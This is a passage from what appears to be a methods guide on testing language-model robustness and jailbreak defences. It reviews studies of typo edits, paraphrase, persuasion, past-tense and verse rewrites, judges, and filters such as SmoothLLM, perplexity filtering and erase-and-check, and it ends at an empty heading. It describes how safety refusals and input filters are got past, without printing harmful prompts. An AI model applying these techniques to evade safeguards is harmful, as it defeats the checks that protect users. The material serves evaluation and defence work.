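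Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some failures would happen without any edit. A model that gets an unaltered question wrong 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 100 attempts. The control should therefore repeat the unaltered prompt as many times as the altered one.

Zhu and colleagues averaged their results over random seeds, and Liu and colleagues altered each description once with each method, so their figures describe typical edits, not the worst of many. Chan and colleagues' experiment supports the general point about search effort, but it can't show how quickly failures add up on a current model. A useful report includes the share of inputs that failed after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 tries, and whether the attacker used earlier answers to choose the next edit.

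### Finding the cause of a failure

If a typo changes an answer, the model may depend on the spelling, on how the text splits into tokens, or on one particular word. To separate spelling from tokenisation, a tester can split the same text into different tokens, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. A failure then can't come from a misspelling. The test requires direct access to the model's tokens, which a chatbot usually doesn't offer.

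The number of tokens isn't a reliable sign of why an edit changed the model's answer. Tran gives examples in which a doubled space changed the answer and lengthened the token sequence, and others in which a confusable word changed the answer without changing the number of tokens.

A tester can check whether a failure depends on a single word by restoring the altered words one at a time and seeing whether the correct answer returns. The word's role in the task also matters. Zhu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, then swapped letters in either those sentences or the relevant text. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant sentences and by 21.0 points for swaps in the relevant text. A test that puts typos anywhere in a long prompt may therefore miss a weakness because most of them land on words that don't affect the task.

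A pass applies only to the edits, edit rate, language and number of tries used in the test. A model that passes with random edits may still fail on optimised ones, and it may change its answer when the same question is asked in entirely different, correctly spelled words.

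## Testing with rewrites that keep the meaning

A rewrite replaces a whole text with a fluent new version. The tester may change its wording, style, tense, language, tone or framing, but the question or request has to stay the same. A good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original, so the tester can't rely on a limit on edit distance to keep the correct answer the same and has to check the meaning of each rewrite directly.

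### Paraphrase and framing

An accurate paraphrase puts the same content in other words, so it has the same correct answer as the original. Framing adds content, such as who is asking, why they want to know, or a reason to say yes, and this can change the correct answer. For example, the right answer to whether a medicine is safe may be different if the person asking adds that she is pregnant.

The same problem arises in tests of safety training. A hospital may want its chatbot to give pharmacists dosage details that it withholds from the public. If a user says they are a pharmacist and gets those details, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Before the test, the tester therefore needs to decide whether the developer's rules allow the added claim to affect the answer.

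A rewrite that adds no context can still change the request while staying on the same topic. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, turned 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, into requests for explanations of the same topics, and 263 were no longer refused. Counting these as jailbreaks would give a success rate of 99%, although explaining the topic may have been the right response.

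### Ordinary questions in other words

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how much benchmark scores depend on wording. The study used one language model to rewrite problems, a second to discard rewrites with a different answer, and a third to mark the results. It tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 accepted rewrites per problem. The rewrites included changes to phrasing, names, setting and order.

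In the table, "worst" is robust accuracy over the original and its rewrites, and "best" is the share of problems for which the model solved at least one version. "Reported" is the usual score on the original wording. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Model | GSM8K: worst | Reported | Best | MMLU: worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
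| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 21.4% | 80.6% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 16.4% | 62.2% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

The best scores on MMLU mean little because someone who guessed independently among four options 20 times would be right at least once 99.7% of the time. Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models tend to gain more. This is partly because a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points.

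The worst scores depend heavily on the quality of the rewrites, which no person checked. If 2% of accepted rewrites had lost a necessary fact, about a third of problems would have at least one faulty version among 20, and even a perfect model would fail those problems. The most damaging change, which broke a problem into a series of smaller questions, eliminated 48.9% of correct answers. In the paper's example, the printed part is a question about the thickness of four books, with no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full version also lacks the measurements.

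When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and grade the rewrites, the average loss fell from 45.9 points to as little as 34.0, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Some failures are clearly real. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly calculated the price of four apples and two oranges in a shop, but got the same sum wrong when the seller was a grower at a farmers' market. Adding only whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, which is a rough estimate of how many answers almost any change would flip.

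Testing more rewrites of each problem also reveals more problems where a result changes. One rewrite per problem revealed only 30% of the problems where any rewrite in the full set changed a result, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the share of questions with a consistent answer fell with each added paraphrase.

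Models may be less sensitive to wording than such scores suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and attributed much of the variation to rigid scoring that rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. When a language model marked the answers instead, scores varied much less and the ranking of models was more consistent. Thakur and colleagues also used a model to mark answers, so strict text matching can't explain their results, but they didn't compare its marks with human ones.

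Open-ended tasks may have no single right answer to match. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel a model's output is, gave the same task in six wordings. Mistral Large 4's mean score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, based on ten responses to each new wording. If every model's score moves by a similar amount, the scores can change a good deal while the ranking stays the same, so a tester should report both the scores and the ranking.

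### Persuasion, tense and verse

In a safety test, the original is usually a plain request that the model refuses, and the tester measures how often the model complies with the rewritten one. The largest controlled comparison is a University of Pennsylvania study of persuasion, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

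Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and statistically significant for 19.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

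The control prompts all asked for the same six substances, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle, so the setting of a request can matter more than the appeal added to it. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the effects also depend on how they wrote each prompt.

The commitment test also differed from the others because its persuasive version began with an easier request, which the model answered, while its control had no earlier exchange. Excluding this test lowers the average effect from 16 points to about 12. The researchers also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the results don't show how often persuasion would work on requests that models refuse firmly.

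An earlier study, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), tested a much simpler change, using a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and with 88% when the attacker could try up to 20 rewrites of each. The first rewrite alone succeeded 57% of the time, which is a fairer comparison with the direct requests. Future-tense rewrites were less effective, succeeding on 61% of requests within 20 tries on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense succeeded on 53% and the future tense on 5%. These models are now old, so the figures don't show how current models respond to a change of tense.

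*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tests a change of style. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, then sent both versions once to each of 25 models. The average attack success rate was 8.08% for the original prompts and 43.07% for the verse. "Universal" in the title is too strong, because the effect varied by model. The rate rose from 10.15% to 66.73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only from 1.10% to 6.14% for GPT-5, and it fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.27% to 0.60%.

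In August 2026, Jordan tested nine models on 60 requests for a negative opinion about some class of institution, keeping each request word for word and changing what came before it. In one condition, the model first refused a larger version of the same request. This raised Claude Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. An average over all the models would have hidden these opposite effects.

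### Two explanations for the failures

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model understands many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a harmful request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

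The researchers tested both explanations on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them in plain form. It complied with 25% when the prompt also contained instructions that ruled out the usual forms of refusal, and with none when the researchers reversed those instructions. This supports the first explanation, since the added text was similar in both versions but only the original version discouraged refusal.

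To test the second explanation, Wei and colleagues encoded the requests. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were off topic or showed that it hadn't understood the request. The weakness appeared only in the model that could read the encoding, as the explanation predicts, but they call their confirmation indirect because they had no access to the models' training.

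Most rewrites mix the two causes. A poem is an unfamiliar form for a harmful request, but it may also engage a model's training to help with creative writing. To separate them, a tester can write four versions of each request:

1. plain wording with no added appeal;
2. an unusual style with no added appeal;
3. plain wording with an added appeal;
4. the unusual style with the same appeal.

Mismatched generalisation is the more likely cause if compliance rises mainly with the unusual style, and competing objectives if it rises mainly with the appeal. As with added strings, a neutral addition of the same length serves as a control. The persuasion study comes closest to this design for testing competing objectives, since each control kept a similar length and setting. Persuasive requests may still be rarer in safety training than plain ones, so even that comparison doesn't fully separate the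 two causes.

Prompts that claim an educational or research purpose are harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) places them under competing objectives because they appeal to the model's helpfulness, but the claim also adds information that, if true, might change the right response.

Helpfulness can override a model's knowledge even when the request isn't disguised. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models with requests that misrepresented equivalent drugs as different. The models complied up to 100% of the time, although they had the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical. This supports the competing-objectives explanation of jailbreaks in general, but the test was about false medical information, so it doesn't show what causes any particular jailbreak.

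Retraining is another way to test for mismatched generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 others. When those refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while wrong refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only from 3% to 6%. The training had therefore mostly filled a specific gap in the model's refusals. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but wrong refusals reached 22%, so part of that improvement came from refusing more in general.

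Some models seem to detect the problem and comply anyway. When OpenAI's o1-preview answered past-tense requests, the summary of its reasoning often mentioned possible harm, then treated the question as a historical one. The reasoning models in the persuasion study sometimes noted that the user was trying to flatter them. Compliance in such cases can't be fully explained by an unfamiliar form hiding the harm.

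According to Jordan's summary, Arditi and co-authors (2024) traced refusal to a single direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that controls whether it refuses. Zhao and co-authors (2025) found that a model's assessment of harmfulness is encoded separately. A tester with access to the activations could run a more direct test by measuring both signals on the plain and rewritten versions of a request. If both weaken, the model has probably failed to recognise the harm. If only the refusal signal weakens, the model has recognised the harm but is less likely to refuse. Neither study establishes which of these happens with poems or persuasive appeals.

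*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) compared how models distribute attention over verse and prose. Almost any change of style will alter attention, so a difference alone wouldn't explain a failure to refuse. The paper reports that several stylistic features together weaken refusal. It also cites follow-up work in which folktales got past refusal slightly more often than poems, so verse isn't essential.

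### When the rewrite no longer asks for the same thing

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a jailbreak works only if enough of the harmful intent survives the rewrite. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem stayed in the same hazard category as its prose original and discarded fewer than 1% of the poems. This check is loose, because a poem can stay in the "privacy" category while asking for something much vaguer. Some of the replies they counted as unsafe may therefore have answered a milder request than the original.

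A better check is to show raters only the rewrite and ask what a complete answer would give the user. Jordan had pairs of language models label whether a full answer would provide something usable, such as a procedure, or only an opinion or explanation. One pair agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, but another agreed on only 75.9% of a smaller, harder set, so people should check a sample of the labels. Raters of translations must be fluent in both languages.

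### When the judge counts harmless replies

Most studies use another language model to decide whether a reply is harmful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored the same experiment with two such judges and a set of fixed rules. The table gives the success rates for direct requests and for up to 20 past-tense rewrites.

| Target | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3 70B as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
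| GPT-4o | 1% → 88% | 1% → 65% | 13% → 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% → 83% | 1% → 66% | 34% → 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% → 53% | 0% → 25% | 8% → 61% |

The fixed rules classified 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as successes, while both model judges classified 1% that way. The rules probably misclassified unusual refusals as compliance. The rewrites raised the success rate under all three judges, but the increase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 53 points under one and 25 under another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read replies from the o1 models and found that many were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggested, and that some gave only generic information.

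Suppose the true success rate is p, and the judge flags a share s of harmful replies and a share h of harmless ones. The measured rate is then

$$\hat p = s\,p+h\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful (p), and the judge flags 90% of those (s) and 5% of the harmless ones (h). The measured rate of harmful replies is then 13.5%. If the rewrites lead to vague, literary replies and the judge wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, the measured rate doubles to 27%, although the model is no more likely to give a harmful answer. Checking the judge only on replies to plain requests would miss this error.

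The judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded automated judges' instructions and found that their verdicts were inconsistent, even though human annotators rated the versions as largely equivalent (76 out of 100 on average). A tester should choose one set of instructions before seeing any results and check whether a second version changes the conclusion.

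Using several judges can help. Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if two models from companies other than the target's agreed that it was, and an author's labels matched their shared verdict on 91.0% of the replies checked. Meincke and colleagues separated full compliance from partial compliance, compared their judge with two human raters and found a correlation of about 0.73. Bisconti and colleagues took a majority vote of three models and collected 2,100 human labels on 600 replies. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote their poems, judged the replies and was one of the models tested, so its quirks could have affected all three stages.

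### When the result measures something else

A target can look more vulnerable when a stronger model writes the rewrites. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, only four of 900 replies reached the highest level of harm when a non-reasoning model replaced the attacking models. To compare targets, a tester should therefore give them all the same rewrites, preferably from more than one source. To find out how vulnerable one target is, the tester needs rewrites made for that target.

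As with words drawn in characters, a low attack success rate may also mean that the model didn't understand the request. In several cases, small models resisted the poems better than larger ones from the same company, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the small models may have missed the meaning. Other models may refuse any request written in an unusual style. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Testers can detect both problems by including harmless requests in the same style.

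The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 29.8% of Jordan's requests when they came first in the conversation, 13.8% after it had refused a larger request, and 0.3% after it had answered a harmless question on the topic. The earlier refusal therefore lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with asking after the harmless question. Using the harmless question as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

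Some widely quoted results have no baseline. Bisconti and colleagues' 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time, but the results don't include prose versions of the same requests, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the verse. The success rate for the 1,200 converted prompts is lower, at 43.07%, but more informative because it can be compared with a matching prose figure.

As with token edits, the baseline needs the same number of tries as the rewrites. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a success rate from one attempt and a rate from the best of many attempts measure different quantities, so the difference between them doesn't show which attack is better.

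### A comparison with a baseline and a confidence interval

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model once in plain wording and once in a new style. The model complies with 12 plain requests (6%) and 40 rewritten ones (20%). Because each request appears in both forms, the tester can sort the results into pairs:

| | Complied when rewritten | Refused when rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Complied when plain | 6 | 6 |
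| Refused when plain | 34 | 154 |

Only the 34 and the 6 requests on which the two forms gave different results affect the difference between the rates. Call these counts b and c, and let n be the number of requests. The difference and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{34-6}{200}=14\%,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 3.0\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 8 to 20 percentage points.

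Raters then read all the rewrites and all the replies that the judge counted as compliant, without knowing which condition each reply came from. They find that 20 rewrites no longer make the original request. The model had refused all 20 of the original requests but complied with ten of the rewrites. The tester removes all 20 pairs. The raters also find that four more replies to rewritten requests contain nothing harmful, so the tester relabels those as refusals.

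That leaves 180 requests, with b = 20 and c = 6. The model complied with 12 plain requests (6.7%) and 26 rewritten ones (14.4%), a difference of 7.8 points with an interval of about 2 to 13. The new style still raises compliance, but by little more than half as much as in the first count. For a full correction, the raters would also have to check a sample of the replies the judge counted as refusals, since it may have missed some harmful ones.

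The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of requests. Repeating each request ten times would give a steadier estimate for that request, but the sample would still contain 180 requests, not 1,800. The tester should average the ten results for each request and then calculate the interval across requests, which Jordan did by repeatedly resampling them. By the same reasoning, the 126,000 conversations in the persuasion study give precise results for six substances but a much less certain estimate for regulated substances in general.

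## Testing language-model safeguards with both token edits and rewrites

Developers often use an input filter to check or alter each prompt before it reaches the language model. A jailbreak then has to get past the filter and still make the model comply.

Researchers designed several well-known filters to stop optimised strings such as those from GCG. These strings look odd, usually stop working after small edits, and come at the end of an otherwise plain request. Each filter exploits one of these features, and a fluent rewrite may have none of them. A filter can therefore be very effective against token edits without stopping any rewrites.

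### Blocking text that looks odd

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1/0.05 = 20.

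Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens of ordinary text, each with a probability of 0.05, followed by an optimised string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0002. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{30\log 0.05+20\log 0.0002}{50}\Big)\approx 182,$$

but the string alone scores 1/0.0002 = 5,000. With a threshold of 1,000, a filter that scores the whole prompt misses the string, because the ordinary text dilutes it. A filter that scores ten tokens at a time catches it. Very short strings can still benefit from dilution, since a window with five ordinary tokens and five odd ones scores only about 316.

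Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter with five models. They set the threshold at the highest score among plain requests from a standard harmful set, so the filter reacted only to the text the attack added. At most 1% of prompts with GCG strings got past the whole-prompt filter, and none got past the windowed one. The filters also blocked about 6% and 9% of ordinary requests, respectively, which Jain and colleagues consider too many for a filter used alone.

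They then optimised the strings for low perplexity as well. Nearly all of these strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The strings were also much less effective as jailbreaks. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 made them more effective and let more of them pass.

None of this helps against text that reads normally. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same limit for attacks that hide instructions in an email the model reads. Perplexity filtering worked "extremely well" against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks.

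### Damaging copies and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that GCG strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. The paper's defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which responses are jailbroken, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority.

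If α is the chance that the changes stop the attack on any one copy, the chance that the vote stops it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, voting makes the more common outcome nearly certain when α is far from 0.5. Counting a five–five tie as a success, the defence works 99.99% of the time if α is 0.9. If α is 0.05, it works about 0.006% of the time, far less often than running the model once on a single damaged copy.

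Optimised strings are close to the first case. With random character swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. A role-play prompt is probably closer to the second case, because a few typos don't change its meaning.

Defenses can still stop some fluent prompts. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts, by 60% relative to the undefended rate, and a perplexity filter reduced it by 32%. Some PAIR prompts evidently depend on their exact wording, so a tester has to measure a prompt's fragility rather than infer it from how natural the prompt looks.

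Robey and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a sharp cut-off, where changing k or more characters of the string always stops the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found a gradual decline instead. For GCG strings on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k random character swaps as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

Six changes bring the attack success rate below 5%, but the fitted curve never falls below 1.3%. The paper therefore proposes a weaker condition, that an attack survives k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. PAIR prompts need more changes than GCG strings to reach the same ε. Because ε comes from measured attacks, the guarantee covers only attacks about as fragile as those.

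### Erasing the end of a prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a certificate for a defence called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which can be any model that labels text as harmful or safe, and a maximum number of tokens to erase, written d:

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Continue until d tokens are gone.
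3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20, the last version checked is the original request. If the filter flags that request as harmful, erase-and-check must also catch the attacked prompt, whatever the 20 tokens are. The certified detection rate therefore equals the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter flags, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version passed 98%.

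Protecting against strings in other places requires more checks. If an attacker may have scattered up to three extra tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt, the defence must check 20,876 versions, including the full prompt.

The certificate covers only text added to a request that the filter already recognises as harmful. If someone rewrites the whole request as a story, erasing parts of the story cannot recover the original request. The filter may still recognise the story as harmful, but it would do so without help from the erasing. The proof remains correct because rewrites are outside the perturbation set it covers.

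### An audit with readable jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested these conditions with readable jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to label the replies, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

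The audit also covered two defences that rewrite prompts. Like SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing takes a vote over the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt, but it paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy instead of changing random characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed it because random character changes gave only moderate protection against PAIR and made ordinary answers worse. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy and asks the model to fill the gaps before the vote.

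Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what they expected to see if each defence's assumption failed. With SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, attacks would succeed at least as often as with no defence. With erase-and-check, attacks would succeed equally often no matter how much the defence erased. Self-denoised smoothing would rebuild the attack from its remaining words, so the outcome would depend on the model. The perplexity filter would flag almost nothing.

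The table gives the attack success rate for each model.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
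| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

No defence changed the mean by more than 2.67 points. Granite and Phi-4 accounted for every success without a defence, and for about 80% or more of successes with each of the five defences. At least for the models and prompts tested, switching models would have helped far more than adding one of these defences.

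The predictions mostly held. The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records. Erase-and-check had exactly the same success rate whether it could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (198 tokens on average at 50%). Erasing tokens never changed the result of its safety filter, which classified every version of the prompt as safe in 84.28% of records and every version as unsafe in the rest.

Pratap and colleagues count 91 records in the all-unsafe group as jailbreaks that the defence missed. This is puzzling because, under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one unsafe version is enough to label a prompt harmful, so erase-and-check should have caught all of them.

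The clearest improvement was on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing cut the attack success rate from 56% to 28%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play for the model to refuse again. On Phi-4, the rate rose with the same defence, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### A filter that flagged nothing

The perplexity results can also show how much to trust the smaller differences in the table. A filter that flags nothing should leave the success rate unchanged, but with the perplexity filter the rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma.

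The fall may have another cause, a separate rule based on token ratios that filtered 803 of the 3,000 records even though their perplexity was below the threshold. But this rule can't explain the rise on Gemma, because blocking prompts can only reduce the number of successful attacks. Erase-and-check also only labels prompts, yet the success rate on DeepSeek rose from 0% to 11% with it. Variation between runs is a likely explanation for such rises, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and the judge can be inconsistent. A rise as large as DeepSeek's could also mean that the two runs used different settings.

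This weakens one of the audit's most striking claims, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for that difference. The same test gives about 0.02 for the fall from 24 to 11 successes in 100 with the perplexity detector, even though the detector had done nothing. The audit also compares 30 pairs of model and defence without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so we would expect one or two such results by chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disturb the surface features a model has learned to refuse. If so, more typos should widen the gap, and checking whether they do would be a better test than the single comparison.

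They also report that 11 of the 30 pairs had a higher success rate than the undefended model. But in 20 of the pairs, the undefended model's rate was already 0%, so it could not fall. In the other ten, the rate rose in four and fell in six.

The main finding doesn't depend on these small differences. With SmoothLLM in place, attacks still succeeded on 49% of prompts for Granite and 38% for Phi-4, whereas Robey and colleagues had reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. However, the two studies used different models, and the audit included no optimised strings. Running GCG on the same six models would have shown whether the defences, as installed, worked on the attacks they were built for. Without that control, readers could mistake a faulty installation for a failure of the defences' assumptions.

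The attacks were also not adaptive. They came from public collections, and nobody adjusted them to a particular defence, so a determined attacker might do considerably better. The four models that refused everything may also have been trained on some of these prompts. Their 0% result shows that they refuse 100 prompts already in circulation, but it is weak evidence that they would refuse new ones.

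### Defence results by attack family

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that inserts punctuation into a prompt. A genetic algorithm chose the characters and where to insert them, using 230 training prompts. The researchers then ran 22 attacks on 33 open models, and another model scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance.

The defence lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48, but its effect varied greatly by attack. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for requests written in cipher and from 9 to 3 for an attack that uses citations. It fell only from 10 to 8 for strings found by random search, which remained the strongest attack with the defence in place.

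Reš and colleagues point out that an attacker can re-optimise such strings against small changes, but they used fixed strings, so this can't explain their result. Robey and colleagues had reduced the success rate of random-search strings to nearly zero with SmoothLLM, which overwrites characters throughout the prompt. AlcaTRAz leaves the original characters in place and spaces its insertions at least four tokens apart, so more of a string may survive. This is only a possible reason for the difference, because the two studies used different models and scoring.

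The order of the families can also be reversed. Yin and colleagues compared defences on Qwen2.5-72B. In the table, SelfDefend uses a second model to look for harmful intent, RAIN has the model evaluate and revise its output as it writes, and Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety first. DoubtProbe, their own defence, summarises a request in a structured form, rebuilds the request from that summary and checks whether anything important is missing. It also checks the original request directly.

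| Defence | Random-search strings | PAIR prompts | Hand-written role-plays | Code and ciphers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 45.1% | 42.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | 4.0% | 15.9% | 37.4% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| RAIN | 0.0% | 11.0% | 39.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Goal Prioritization | 7.0% | 3.7% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| DoubtProbe | 0.0% | 4.9% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
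| SmoothLLM | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 96.4% |

Random-search strings were by far the strongest attack on the undefended model, but hand-written role-plays were the strongest when the model was defended by SelfDefend, RAIN, Goal Prioritization or DoubtProbe. A tester who used only random-search strings, because they worked best on the undefended model, would have concluded that RAIN and DoubtProbe were perfect.

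In Yin and colleagues' test, SmoothLLM appeared to stop every attack, but it also refused almost every harmless request. Robey and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of usefulness with their own version. For example, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Whatever caused the difference, the low attack success rates in Yin and colleagues' test are not evidence that SmoothLLM can tell a jailbreak from an ordinary request.

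GCG strings succeeded only 7% of the time on undefended Qwen2.5, compared with 5% for plain harmful requests. DoubtProbe reduced the GCG rate to zero, but from such a low starting rate, this shows little about how it would handle strings optimised for Qwen2.5.

Defences that work inside the model can be just as uneven. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on seven attacks. On Llama 3.1, CAST stopped every AutoDAN prompt but no cipher prompts, averaging 63% across the seven attacks. On Qwen2.5, Jailbreak Antidote averaged about 70%, stopping every GCG prompt but only 3% of those from ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a request inside another scenario. The paper's own method, also called TERM, was more consistent on these two models, stopping at least 89% of the prompts from each attack. On the newer Qwen3-8B, however, it only raised the share of ReNeLLM prompts stopped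 from 10% to 14%.

Averages can also mislead within a single attack family if most replies are either refusals or full answers. In Reš and colleagues' experiment, RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of a prompt, lowered the average harm score from 6.65 to 5.52, but the share of replies scoring 8 to 10 rose from 49.8% to 52.7%.

These studies measured fixed attacks, except for some adaptive tests by Yin and colleagues. Reš and colleagues cite later work in which adaptive attacks usually had success rates above 95% against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters. Robey and colleagues had found an adaptive version of GCG no stronger than the ordinary one, probably because their search was too weak.

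### Testing the assumption directly

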